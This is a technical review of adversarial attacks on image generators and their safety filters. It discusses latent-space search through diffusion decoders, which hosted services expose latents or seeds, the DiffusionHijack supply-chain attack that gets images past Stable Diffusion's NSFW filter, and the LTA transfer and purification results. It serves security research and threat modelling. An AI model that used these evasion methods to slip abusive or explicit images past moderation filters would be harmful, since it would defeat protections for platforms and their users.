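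The decoder does not simply suppress fine detail. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (Rao, Qu and Moyer, 2025) studied the largest singular values of $J$, which measure how strongly the decoder stretches changes in particular latent directions. The directions stretched most appeared to produce fine pixel changes. This is compatible with the compression argument if the decoder can produce only a limited selection of fine textures but produces those strongly. The pattern a pixel attacker would choose is probably not among them, but the classifier may be sensitive to another pattern that is.

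### Fewer dimensions do not guarantee safety

Godfrey and colleagues tested how the number of dimensions affects an attack by letting a standard gradient attack on ResNet-50 change only a random selection of pixel values. The success rate fell sharply only when the selection was smaller than about 10% of the values. With a limit on the change to each value, success depended on that limit multiplied by the share of dimensions available. With a limit on the Euclidean size of the whole change, success depended on the square root of the share.

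Stable Diffusion 1.5's latent has 2.1% as many values as the image. If the decoder's range were a random set of directions, matching a pixel attack would take 48 times the limit per value, or about 7 times the overall size. But Godfrey and colleagues cautioned that a well-chosen set of directions can probably do better than a random one, and the decoder's directions are far from random. They contain the shapes, colours and textures that a classifier trained on photographs relies on, so the factors of 48 and 7 are not estimates of the protection a decoder gives.

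Fawzi and colleagues' theorem also gives little reason to rely on compression, because its bound on the distance to a differently labelled image doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. A distance of 2 is 1.6% of the length of a typical noise array with 16,384 values, and 6.3% for one with 1,024. Sixteenfold compression therefore makes the necessary change larger relative to the noise, but still small.

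Fewer dimensions can even help a searcher who doesn't have the filter's weights, because they have to estimate a useful direction by trying random changes and observing the filter's decisions. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) restricted these changes to a smaller, well-chosen set of directions and needed fewer queries for a given size of change.

Within months, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) also gave a direct counterexample to the idea behind Defense-GAN. It found images of handwritten digits within the GAN's range that looked like the originals but that the classifier labelled differently. A perfect version of the defence would have left these images unchanged. The actual defence finds a matching GAN image only approximately, so it altered some of them, and a second attack aimed at the complete system succeeded 45% of the time. Restricting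 a classifier to generated images therefore removes only the mistakes outside the generator's range.

### Attacks on the generator itself

Artists can add a faint pattern to a picture so that a diffusion model produces a poor result when someone uses it to edit the picture. *Pixel is a Barrier* (Xue and Chen, 2024) compares how well this works against latent diffusion models and against models that denoise pixels directly. It does not test the decoder's limit, though its title may suggest that it does.

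Xue and Chen allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16 levels out of 255. The FID of Stable Diffusion 1.5's edits rose from 45 to 226 (higher is worse). For Guided Diffusion, a pixel-space model, it rose only from 109 to 110. Xue and Chen blamed the encoder, citing earlier measurements in which pixel changes produced latent changes up to ten times as large. A pixel-space model has no encoder to amplify the changes, and it has learned to remove random noise of many strengths.

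That attack passes a pixel change through the encoder to cause a bad edit, whereas latent search passes a latent change through the decoder to make the filter misclassify the image. Ordinary text-to-image generation doesn't use the encoder, so the attack's result doesn't show which changes the decoder blocks.

Xue and Chen provide some support for the idea that denoising removes faint patterns. They added noise to protected pictures and denoised them with a pixel-space model called DeepFloyd IF. For one protection method, this lowered the FID of later edits from 297 to 161, close to the 166 for unprotected pictures. But those patterns came from outside the model, whereas a latent search scores each attempt by the finished image and so selects for features that survive the model's own denoising.

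Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, then found an effective attack on pixel-space editing. They targeted the denoising network's internal features and made their changes in the latent space of a separate autoencoder. Their poster on the work explained that pixel-space models resist pixel-level changes but remain vulnerable to perceptual ones. Sending the changes through a decoder was part of what made this attack work.

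Research on the geometry of VAEs has a similar gap. It often uses the pullback metric, $J^\top J$, which gives the size of the output change that a small input change produces. *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry* (Khan and Storkey, 2023) uses the encoder's metric to find the pixel changes that shift the latent most. On small images of digits and clothing, changes in these directions hardly affected the input's appearance but greatly altered the reconstruction. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (Lu and Chen, 2023) changes the latents directly and finds that the decoded digits, clothing and faces deteriorate as the changes grow.

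Both papers show that parts of a VAE can amplify small changes, which counts against the idea that a decoder mainly dampens them. But both attacks aimed to spoil the reconstruction, with no separate classifier to mislead. The classifier matters because the limit depends on the decoder and the filter together. In the four-pixel example, the decoder has the same $J^\top J$ in both rows of the table, yet latent search can change only the second classifier's score. Measuring the decoder alone therefore cannot establish the limit.

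### Autoencoders with more channels

Autoencoders differ in how many values, called channels, they store at each position of the latent. According to *oboro* (2025), Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL have four channels, while FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 have 16, which preserve more detail in facial expressions, textures and small text. Other recent autoencoders have even more channels but fewer positions.

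*Wan-Image* (2026), a technical report on an image generator, compares six of them on 5,000 images. The ratio in the table counts only red, green and blue values. PSNR measures how closely the reconstruction matches the original, and higher is better.

| Autoencoder | Reduction in height and width | Channels | Pixel values per latent value | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 34.8 |
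| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 33.0 |
| Qwen-Image-Layered | 8 | 16 | 12 | 33.4 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 16 | 32 | 24 | 33.7 |
| Wan2.2 | 16 | 48 | 16 | 33.7 |
| Wan-Image | 16 | 48 | 16 | 35.4 |

All six have a lower ratio than Stable Diffusion 1.5's 48, so a search has two to four times as many latent values to adjust for an image of the same size. However, the ratio is only a rough guide to what an autoencoder preserves, since Wan-Image's compresses more than FLUX.1's but has a higher PSNR.

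These PSNR values correspond to a typical error of roughly 4 to 6 brightness levels out of 255. The weakest attack that Xue and Chen tested allowed changes of up to 4 levels. Current autoencoders therefore still lose detail about as large as an entire pixel attack, and may exclude much of the pattern such an attack would use.

The additional channels seem to carry fine detail. When *DA-VAE* (2026) set the added detail channels of its autoencoder to zero, fine features such as faces and text disappeared. *Toward Diffusible High-Dimensional Latent Spaces* (2025) found that the decoder of a 128-channel autoencoder relied mostly on the rapidly varying part of the latent to reconstruct details.

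Extending the four-pixel example shows how this could affect a filter. Suppose the decoder gets a third latent value, which it adds to the first pixel and subtracts from the second, so that it can draw a stripe in half of the row. For the classifier with weights (1, −1, 1, −1), the largest score change from latents rises from 0 to 0.2, half of what a pixel attack achieves, so the decoder now limits the search only partly.

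Developers have reasons not to add channels indefinitely. In *Both Semantics and Reconstruction Matter* (2025), at 112 channels reconstruction stopped improving and generated images began to match their prompts less well. The paper suggests that channels beyond about 96 mainly add high-frequency detail, which takes up the diffusion model's capacity. A large latent can also leave out fine detail if its encoder wasn't trained to keep it. *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (2026) describes this problem in autoencoders that take their latents from networks trained to recognize what an image shows.

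### Models without a decoder

Some recent generators have no VAE decoder. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes several, including JiT, PixelDiT and HiDream-O1-Image, and argues that training on real pixels gives a model more direct control over edges, textures and text. Until recently, such models were mostly small or limited to fixed image classes.

Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, made pixel-space generation work at scale. Training in pixel space from the start was slower than training on latents, even with more than 20 billion image-text pairs. The team suspected that a VAE makes learning easier by suppressing fine variation, so they trained a latent model first and then converted it to pixel space. The converted models matched their latent counterparts in overall quality and generated images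 3.18 to 4.75 times as fast, which gives developers a practical reason to drop the decoder.

The compression argument does not apply to diffusion models without a decoder. The final denoised array is the image itself, so changing it is an ordinary pixel attack. The initial noise has as many values as the image.

A pixel-space model converted from a latent model can keep some of the latent model's limits. When Jiang and colleagues trained one only on images generated by the original latent model, it kept faults such as malformed lettering. Adding real photographs to the training data corrected them. The images a pixel-space model tends to produce therefore still depend on its training images, even though it has no compressed latent.

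One intermediate design, described in *Decoding Without a Decoder* (2026), keeps the latent denoising process but calculates the pixels with a simple linear layer attached to the diffusion model. The image still depends on a compressed latent, so the dimension argument still holds, but $J$ now describes the diffusion model's layers instead of a separate decoder.

In a fully pixel-space model, only the denoising steps can limit a search over the initial noise. Pan and colleagues used such a model to audit ResNet-50, and the search still succeeded about half the time.

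## The case that attackers seldom control the latents

Latent search is useful to an attacker only if they can set the latent or the initial noise and need to get past a filter that someone else controls. Sceptics argue that few people are in that position. Someone who runs an open model can switch its filter off, and someone who uses a hosted service usually can't set the latent or the noise. Sceptics accept that latent search can work in a laboratory, but doubt that many people outside one would have a reason to use it.

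The argument extends a criticism that security researchers have made of work on adversarial examples in general.

### What real attackers are likely to do

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that most papers on defences against adversarial examples used threat models unrelated to any specific security problem. A typical paper gave the attacker a randomly chosen image and allowed only a tiny change to it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make changes nobody could notice, and found no compelling example.

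They described attackers with more freedom. Someone who harasses a person by posting compromising pictures can change those pictures visibly, as long as the person stays recognizable. A troll who wants to get any objectionable image onto a social network can choose the image freely. Neither has to keep the pixels close to those of an original. Latent search suits such attackers better than a faint pixel pattern does, because it can change the pose or background while keeping the subject. This part of the criticism therefore makes latent search look more realistic than the attacks the criticism was aimed at.

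Gilmer and colleagues also asked whether the attacker would have an easier option. Researchers often motivated their work with the example of a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads, but knocking the sign over takes less effort and no knowledge of machine learning. If attackers can reach their goal without making a classifier err, research on its errors may miss what matters for the system's security. Gilmer and colleagues added that a useful threat model should not allow any attack that is both practical and always successful.

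Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that actual attackers use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then examined a security company's phishing detector, which had given uncertain results for roughly 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. A small sample of the rest used tricks that had been known for decades.

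In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted a solution first and the winners last, so the number of queries is a poor measure of human effort. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

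This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from phishing and spam, and an incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported, so it may miss successful evasions. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote that they could not yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, also states that there is no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients to evade detection, but it cites earlier work led by Apruzzese for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

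Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, rated white-box evasion as impractical for an average company, because the necessary information is hard to get and anyone who has it probably has easier ways to do harm. For example, changing a patient's medical record takes less effort than altering a scan to mislead a diagnostic model. They rated evasion with partial or minimal knowledge as realistic, since the attacker only has to submit inputs and observe the results, but they cited tests in which imperfect knowledge cut the success rate from 100% to 33% or less.

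Raff and colleagues made an exception for models that companies ship to end users, who can take them apart. Open image generators fit this exception well, because anyone can download them, often together with a filter. Attackers can therefore gain white-box knowledge of such a system with very little effort, so the sceptical argument about open models has to rest only on the claim that attackers have easier options.

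Even a rare attack can justify a defence if its consequences are bad enough. Raff and colleagues calculated how much accuracy a company should give up for a more robust classifier. Let $A$ be the ordinary classifier's accuracy and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary classifier, that the robust one handles attacks as well as any other input, and that all errors cost the same. Ignoring training costs, the robust classifier is worth using if it loses no more accuracy than

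$$z = pA$$

With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the acceptable loss is 0.95 percentage points. This assumes that all errors are equally harmful, which is doubtful for a safety filter, since a missed image of abuse does far more harm than a wrongly blocked holiday photograph. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss by the same comparison rises to about 8.7 points.

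### Who controls the latents and who controls the filter

The table lists five situations in which a generated image meets a filter.

| Situation | Who controls the latents and noise | Who controls the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Local model with its own filter | The user | The user |
| Local model, image posted to a platform | The user | The platform |
| Hosted service that accepts a seed | The service, though the user can choose the seed | The service |
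| Hosted service that accepts latents | The user | The service |
| Compromised software supply chain | The intruder | The operator, unless the intruder changes the filter too |

Someone who rents a cloud server and installs an open model on it counts as a local user here, because they control the software.

### Local models

A local user has everything a latent search requires. Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for running diffusion models, and its documentation page *Text-to-image* describes how users can supply their own initial noise and read the latents after each denoising step. The library also returns whether the filter flagged each image as NSFW. However, the filter is a component of the program, like the text encoder and the VAE, and the user decides whether it runs.

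Anyone with the access that Pan and colleagues' attack on Stable Diffusion's own filter requires can also run the generator unfiltered. Switching the filter off is practical and always works, so by Gilmer and colleagues' standard this isn't a useful threat model. The attack is more useful to developers, who can find out what a filter misses before they rely on it in a hosted service.

A company could make its filter harder to remove by building it into a locked phone app. But someone skilled enough to extract the filter's weights could avoid the filter by installing an open generator elsewhere. Latent search would make sense only if they wanted images from the app's own model.

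### Images posted to a platform

Someone who runs a model locally controls every latent and can switch off the local filter, but a social network that checks uploads with its own filter can still block the image. The harasser and the troll that Gilmer and colleagues described can both be in this position, so the sceptics leave out a realistic case when they treat a local model and a hosted service as the only options.

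The attacker probably doesn't have the platform's filter, so success would depend on whether images that fool a public filter also fool the platform's. AdvDiff's targeted version transferred unevenly between classifiers of ordinary objects, and transfer between safety filters could be better or worse.

Platforms can also limit how much an attacker learns from failed attempts. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that a social network might ban an account the first time it uploads a pornographic image. Apruzzese and colleagues described Facebook's spam detection system, in which an attacker must get past all of several layers. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The final decision combines several layers and isn't immediate, so the attacker may not know which layer caught them. Raff and colleagues suggested making attackers sign up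 with a credit card and retraining models regularly, so that an attack stops working after a while.

Pixel attacks face these obstacles too, but they work on any picture and don't need a generator. Gilmer and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had yet defeated within the usual limit on pixel changes. When they allowed obvious changes that left the digit readable, one simple attack found an error in a median of 6 queries, without access to the model's weights or training data. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary image changes could cause errors in three commercial moderation services, so attackers may not need the extra effort of a latent search.

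Latent search could become more attractive if platforms learned to resist easier methods. It might also appeal to an attacker who wants an image without visible signs of editing. It could become easier too, because once somebody publishes a working tool, other people can use it without understanding gradients. Researchers would therefore learn more about this threat by testing how well latent search transfers to moderation services than by further attacking filters that the user already controls.

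### What hosted services accept

The documentation of current hosted services mostly supports the sceptics. Two of the pages describe versions of FLUX.2, an image model from Black Forest Labs. Magnific's *Black Forest Labs FLUX.2 [flex]* lists settings for image size, number of steps, guidance strength and a seed between 0 and 4,294,967,295. Cloudflare's *flux 2 max* describes an optional integer seed that makes generation reproducible. In both cases, the documented way to influence the noise is to choose a seed.

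OpenAI's documented settings include the image's background, how much computation the model spends planning the image, and a moderation level of "low" or "auto". The two FLUX.2 services let callers set a moderation tolerance from 0 to 5, with 5 the most permissive. A success rate measured at one moderation setting may not apply at another.

Many services also accept reference images. Magnific accepts up to four and Cloudflare's *FLUX.2 [max]* up to eight. The model converts these images into internal numbers, so users have some influence over those numbers by changing the pixels. But users still don't choose the initial noise or the final latent, and Cloudflare describes moderation of inputs as well as outputs. An attack through a reference image would be closer to the pixel attacks on image editing that Xue and Chen studied than to latent search.

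### Why choosing a seed is sampling

Gradient search relies on small changes to the noise, which seeds don't allow. A good random number generator turns seeds 41 and 42 into noise arrays that are no more alike than those from any other two seeds. The seed is also a whole number, so the score has no gradient with respect to it.

A user can't get around this by running a gradient search on a local copy and then looking for a seed that reproduces the result. Suppose the search finds a noise array for Stable Diffusion 1.5 that produces a beagle that a classifier calls a teapot. An array from a randomly chosen seed will typically lie at a distance of

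$$\sqrt{2 \times 16{,}384} \approx 181$$

from it. The distance varies very little from seed to seed, because it adds up differences across thousands of values. Even the closest of 4.3 billion seeds would be about 176 away. In the examples based on Fawzi and colleagues' theorem, distances of 2 to 4 were enough to change a classifier's decision, so an array 176 away has essentially nothing in common with the one the search found.

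What the user can do is try one seed after another and wait for a mistake. If a classifier mislabels a share $q$ of the beagles that a model generates, the chance of finding at least one mislabelled beagle with $N$ seeds is

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

When $q$ is 2%, trying 35 seeds gives about an even chance of at least one success. When $q$ is 0.01%, the same chance takes about 6,900 seeds. The user learns nothing from a failed attempt about which seed to try next, whereas each step of a gradient search starts from the result of the previous step.

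Gilmer and colleagues called this kind of attempt a test set attack. The attacker changes nothing about the input and hopes the classifier will get it wrong. Success depends on how often the filter misses NSFW images that the model ordinarily produces, so an operator can estimate the risk by generating many images and having people check those that pass. Someone who keeps pressing "generate again" is doing the same thing, perhaps unintentionally.

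Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with the others about how much can be inferred about a classifier's security from its overall amount of error. He thought it also mattered whether attackers could easily find the errors, repeat them and use them against other models. By these criteria, seeds are still less useful than control of the noise. A seed that once got an image past the filter may do so again if the service keeps the same model and settings, but with the same prompt it only reproduces the same picture. An attacker who controlled the noise could make small changes to noise that had worked and look for other images that pass.

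### Services that accept latents

At least one hosted service has let users submit latents directly. Hugging Face's *Hybrid Inference* describes a free, experimental service, launched in March 2025, that runs the VAE decoder remotely for people whose computers lack the memory. According to Hugging Face's *Hybrid Inference API Reference*, the user sends a latent and gets an image back. The documented settings cover things such as scaling and file formats, but not moderation.

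This is a counterexample to the claim that hosted services never accept latents, but it adds little new threat. The service doesn't produce the latent, so the user must have made it, usually by running the denoising network locally. The decoder for a model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 is part of the same public download. If the server blocked an image, the user could run the decoder on their own computer, perhaps more slowly. The case is therefore almost the same as a local model with its own filter.

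The threat would be more serious if a company kept its generator private but let customers supply the initial noise. Customers would have a reason to search, because they couldn't run that generator anywhere else. They couldn't compute gradients without the weights, but they could estimate a useful direction from the filter's decisions. Query limits would slow the search, and fresh noise added on the server would interfere with it. A company that accepts only seeds avoids the problem, since its customers can't make small changes to the noise.

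### DiffusionHijack and the software supply chain

Sometimes the person who controls the noise isn't the one using the model. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies an intruder who gets malicious code into someone else's image generation system, for example through a software package the operator installs. The code replaces the function that draws the initial noise, so the model starts from noise the intruder chose, although its weights haven't changed.

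You et al. tested two versions on Stable Diffusion. One always returns the same stored array, and the other fixes the seed, which also determines any noise that a stochastic sampler adds later. When the user entered the prompt that the intruder had expected, every run produced exactly the intended image. The average structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, was 1.00 over 100 trials for each model and setting. We should expect this when the noise, prompt and settings are all fixed.

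The intruder has much less control over other prompts. The abstract says the attack works whatever the user's prompt, but the paper later explains that the result depends on how the noise interacts with the prompt. At the usual guidance strength, the average similarity was 0.222 when the intruder didn't know the prompt, compared with 0.109 when the noise came from a trusted source. In the main test, ordinary images from the same model at the same guidance strength had an average similarity of about 0.18. The fixed noise seems to influence the composition, but it doesn't determine what the model draws.

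The attack reportedly got past Stable Diffusion 1.5's safety filter in 98% to 100% of 50 trials. However, You and colleagues explain that the intruder can choose latents that the filter doesn't flag. If someone generates many images, keeps one that the filter passed and then reproduces it exactly, the filter will pass it every time. The success rate therefore mostly shows that the image was reproducible, and is little evidence of how often the filter makes mistakes.

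It also isn't clear that the filter made any mistakes in this test. The results table describes the targets as NSFW, but the paper reports no independent check, by people or another classifier, that the images that passed were still NSFW. Some may have passed because they were harmless. The paper treats the high pass rate as evidence that moderation systems can't tell hijacked images from benign ones, but that conclusion requires knowing which images were benign.

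The only other measurement of content is a "CLIP shift" of 2.2 to 2.6, which the paper defines as the cosine distance between the embeddings of the user's prompt and the image. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it can't exceed 2. The reported numbers must measure something else or contain an error. Even a correct distance would show only that the image differs from the prompt, not that it is unsafe.

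An intruder who can replace the noise function could probably change the filter too, since both often run in the same program. Disabling the filter would be simpler and would work for every image. The malicious code also has to be somewhere in the software, so an operator could find it by comparing the installed files with the official versions. You and colleagues call their attack inherently undetectable, emphasizing that it leaves the model's weights untouched, but they also recommend auditing the components that generate random numbers and checking their behaviour while the system runs.

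Replacing the noise could still make sense if the filter ran on a separate server that the intruder couldn't reach. The intruder would probably be trying to embarrass a company or harm its users, because someone who only wanted the picture could make it on their own computer. You et al. ran their experiments on a single workstation, so they didn't test an attack on a system with a separate filter.

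## Does the decoder block misleading changes or only reshape them?

According to the Jacobian argument, the decoder should weaken a latent search but rarely stop it. In March 2026, Shaar and colleagues tested such a search, Latent Transfer Attack (LTA), which changes the final latent in Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder. LTA still fooled ordinary image classifiers after decoding. The decoder seems mainly to have reshaped the misleading changes, which came out broader and smoother than those from pixel attacks. However, the changes also exceeded the stated limit, so LTA's lead over pixel attacks is hard to interpret.

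### A search through the decoder alone

LTA encodes a photograph into a latent, then adjusts the latent until a classifier mislabels the decoded image. It uses no prompt or denoising, so it tests the decoder on its own. Shaar and colleagues used images of 256 by 256 pixels, which have 196,608 colour values each, compared with 4,096 values in the latent.

The full method adds three things to this basic search. It runs the classifier on randomly resized and cropped versions of the image, so that the result doesn't depend on the exact position of each pixel. It penalizes pixel changes of more than 16 brightness levels out of 255. It also periodically smooths the latent change by averaging each position with its neighbours.

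Shaar and colleagues ran LTA on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They used one classifier, the source, to make each set of adversarial examples, then tested the set on nine classifiers, including the source. The average success rate was 89.9% with ResNet-50 as the source, 92.4% with ResNet-152 and 98.4% with VGG-16. LTA fooled the source every time, and the averages on the other eight classifiers were about 88.7%, 91.5% and 98.3%.

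The table shows what each part of the method contributed, with ResNet-50 as the source model. PSNR is measured against the original photograph, so higher values mean a closer match.

| Treatment of the photographs | Average success | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding and decoding only | 10.2% | 25.98 |
| Latent search | 96.8% | 19.87 |
| Latent search with random resizing and cropping | 98.1% | 19.31 |
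| Latent search with smoothing | 82.0% | 22.98 |
| Full method | 89.9% | 22.26 |

The first row is a control, because the autoencoder loses detail and could cause errors without any search. The error rate was only 10.2%, and the classifiers would probably have made some of those errors anyway. *TRAIL* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured error rates between 3.8% and 19.9% for eight classifiers on a similar set of untouched photographs. The search therefore accounts for nearly all of the 96.8%. If the decoder blocked most misleading changes, the search could not have caused so many errors.

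Smoothing lowered the success rate by almost 15 points. One explanation is that some of the most useful changes varied sharply between neighbouring positions in the latent, and smoothing removed them. But smoothing also made the changes smaller, as the higher PSNR shows, and smaller changes are usually less effective. Shaar and colleagues did not compare smoothed and unsmoothed changes of the same size, so both explanations remain possible.

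There are also signs that the decoder excluded some useful changes. Five of the nine classifiers were convolutional networks, which analyse small neighbourhoods of pixels. The other four were vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and compare them. With ResNet-50 as the source, LTA fooled the transformers 86.5% of the time, compared with 68.1% for P2FA, a strong pixel attack. But P2FA fooled the other four convolutional networks more often than LTA did, 94.5% of the time compared with 90.9%. Each attack led on the same type of classifier when ResNet-152 was the source, but LTA led on both types with VGG-16.

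Shaar and colleagues suggest that pixel attacks rely on fine patterns that mostly affect one kind of network, while changes made through the decoder tend to be broader and affect both kinds. If so, attacks through the decoder would succeed less often than pixel attacks against classifiers similar to the source, but more often against dissimilar ones. An attacker who doesn't know which filter a service uses might prefer them for that reason.

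### The limit that the images exceeded

PSNR can show whether the images stayed within the limit of 16 levels. For an image whose values run from 0 to 255, it is

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{RMSE}}$$

where RMSE is the root-mean-square change, a kind of average over all the colour values. If no value changes by more than 16 levels, the RMSE can't exceed 16, and the PSNR must be at least

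$$20\log_{10}\frac{255}{16} \approx 24.05\ \text{dB}$$

With ResNet-50 as the source, LTA's average PSNR was 22.26 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of about 20 levels. The average can't fall below 24.05 dB if every image stays within the limit, so at least some images exceeded it. With VGG-16 as the source, the average was 18.75 dB, or about 29 levels. The highest success rate in the paper, 98.4%, therefore came with the largest changes.

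The limit didn't hold because it was only a penalty. The search averages the amount by which changes exceed the limit over all colour values and weighs that average against the classifier's error, so large changes can remain if they mislead the classifier enough. Shaar and colleagues used a penalty instead of clipping the pixels because a clipped image would no longer correspond to its latent.

They also varied the limit from 4 to 32 levels, but average success stayed between about 89.5% and 89.9%. The penalty probably had little influence, though they concluded that smaller limits can work nearly as well. A strict limit of 4 levels would require a PSNR of at least 36.1 dB, and encoding and decoding a photograph had lowered the average to 25.98 dB before any search began.

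The six pixel-based methods compared with LTA seem to have stayed within the 16-level limit. Across the three sources, their average PSNRs were between 24.89 and 27.82 dB, which corresponds to typical changes of about 10 to 15 levels. These averages are consistent with a strict limit but don't prove one. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, because its benchmark enforced a limit of 16 levels. On the seven unseen classifiers that both teams used, P2FA's success rates in that benchmark were within about 4 points of those that Shaar and colleagues reported.

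The other rival, DiffAttack, had no pixel limit because Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, considered such limits a poor measure of what people notice. DiffAttack reverses a few denoising steps to get a noisy latent from a photograph, changes that latent and denoises it again. It is also designed to keep the photograph's structure, using the diffusion model's record of which parts of the image resemble each other. Its average PSNR in Shaar and colleagues' tests was 22.64 to 23.31 dB, so it too changed some pixels by more than 16 levels in at least some images.

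The comparison therefore let LTA change images more than the pixel attacks could. Shaar and colleagues did not run the pixel attacks with a looser limit or LTA with a strict one, so it is unknown how much of LTA's lead came from this difference. The results also don't establish how much the decoder increases the smallest change that works, because none of these attacks looked for it.

### How visible the changes were

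Shaar and colleagues showed eight people images one at a time and asked whether each was original or modified. The images included 50 clean photographs and 50 from each of four attacks. The PSNR and success figures in the table use ResNet-50 as the source model.

| Images | What the attack changes | Judged original | PSNR (dB) | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | Nothing | 91.5% | – | – |
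| DiffAttack | Partly denoised latent | 57.0% | 23.31 | 51.1% |
| GI-FGSM | Pixels | 19.2% | 25.86 | 52.2% |
| LTA | Final latent | 19.0% | 22.26 | 89.9% |
| P2FA | Pixels | 11.5% | 26.92 | 83.4% |

People noticed LTA's changes about as often as those of GI-FGSM, a much simpler pixel attack, but LTA succeeded far more often. That advantage doesn't depend on the pixel limit. LTA was also slightly more successful than P2FA, and its changes were slightly harder to notice. DiffAttack's images looked by far the most natural, but they fooled the classifiers only about half the time, or 45.9% of the time when the source classifier is excluded.

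DiffAttack changed the photographs more than either pixel attack did, as measured by PSNR, but people accepted its images much more often. A high PSNR means that the pixel values are close to the originals, but a faint, regular pattern can leave PSNR high and still look wrong.

Shaar and colleagues described the study as small and its result as only an indication of direction. The study also lacked a control group of photographs passed through the autoencoder without a search. Some participants may have noticed the autoencoder's own blurring or distortion, which would make the search's changes in both latent attacks seem more visible than they were.

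Running LTA's search for longer raised the success rate but made the images look worse, and stronger smoothing did the reverse. The search is also slow, taking about 38 seconds per image on a V100 graphics processor, compared with 23 seconds for P2FA, 0.5 for GI-FGSM and 68 for DiffAttack.

Visible changes matter less to attackers like the harasser that Gilmer and colleagues described, who only needs the subject to stay recognizable.

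### What the frequency analysis found

The Fourier transform splits any change to an image into waves of different frequencies and calculates how much of the change lies at each frequency. A low-frequency wave varies slowly across the picture, as when one side of a dog becomes a little darker, while a high-frequency wave alternates from one pixel to the next.

Shaar and colleagues subtracted the original photographs from the attacked versions of 100 images and calculated the frequencies of the differences. LTA's changes were more concentrated at low frequencies than those of any other attack they tested, and their strength fell more steeply towards high frequencies. In the examples they showed, LTA's changes followed the object in the picture, while pixel attacks spread a texture over the whole image.

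The subtraction captures both the attack's changes and the autoencoder's own errors. Those errors probably add high frequencies, because the autoencoder loses mostly fine detail, so the attack's changes may be even smoother than measured.

The decoder alone may not have caused the smoothness. The full LTA method deliberately smooths the latent change, and its random resizing also discourages patterns that depend on single pixels. Shaar and colleagues did not publish the frequencies of the changes produced by the basic search without these additions. Their explanation fits the decoder's training, which favoured plausible surfaces. However, Rao and colleagues found that the latent directions this kind of decoder stretches most seem to produce fine pixel changes. The decoder can therefore produce some fine texture, and LTA's additions may have steered the search away from it.

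One experiment suggests that low frequencies aren't what makes an attack transfer. In *IDATA*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) search over partly denoised latents and allow only their low-frequency part to change. This restriction kept the images closer to the originals but lowered average success from 67.3% to 65.0%, although the team credits it with better transfer in the abstract. Smoothing in LTA also improved appearance while slightly reducing success.

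### Why broad changes can survive purification

With ResNet-50 as the source model, LTA still succeeded 63.9% of the time after DiffPure added noise to the images and then removed it. In Shaar and colleagues' comparison, the next best attack, DiffAttack, succeeded 35.5% of the time, and the best pixel attack 29.4%. With VGG-16 as the source model, LTA succeeded 88.1% of the time and DiffAttack 41.4%.

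A simple denoiser shows why frequency could matter. Natural images have most of their power at low frequencies, whereas random Gaussian noise has the same power at all of them. Let $S(f)$ be the typical power of natural images at frequency $f$, and let $N$ be the power of the noise. Among denoisers that only scale each frequency up or down, the one with the smallest average error multiplies it by

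$$\frac{S(f)}{S(f)+N}$$

Suppose that at some low frequency natural images have 100 times as much power as the noise. The denoiser keeps 99% of the variation there, including any change an attacker made. At a high frequency where images have only a hundredth of the noise's power, it keeps about 1%. The denoiser can't distinguish the attack from the picture at either frequency, but it removes more of the fine changes because fine variation is more likely to be noise.

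A diffusion model is a far better denoiser than this one because it has also learned what objects look like. It can restore fine fur on a dog by generating plausible new fur. But the new fur needn't contain the attacker's pattern, so the pattern can still be lost.

The IDATA tests also show that cleaning images with DiffPure weakens latent attacks less than pixel attacks. Pan, Chen and colleagues attacked a classifier called Mixer-B, then retested it on the cleaned images. The success rates of two pixel attacks fell by 52.4 and 41.5 percentage points. Those of five attacks based on diffusion models fell by 6.8 to 15.8 points, with IDATA's falling the least. Chen, Chen and colleagues had found a similar difference with Inception v3 in 2023. DiffPure restored 13.9 points of accuracy after DiffAttack, but 21.5 to 55.5 points after five pixel attacks.

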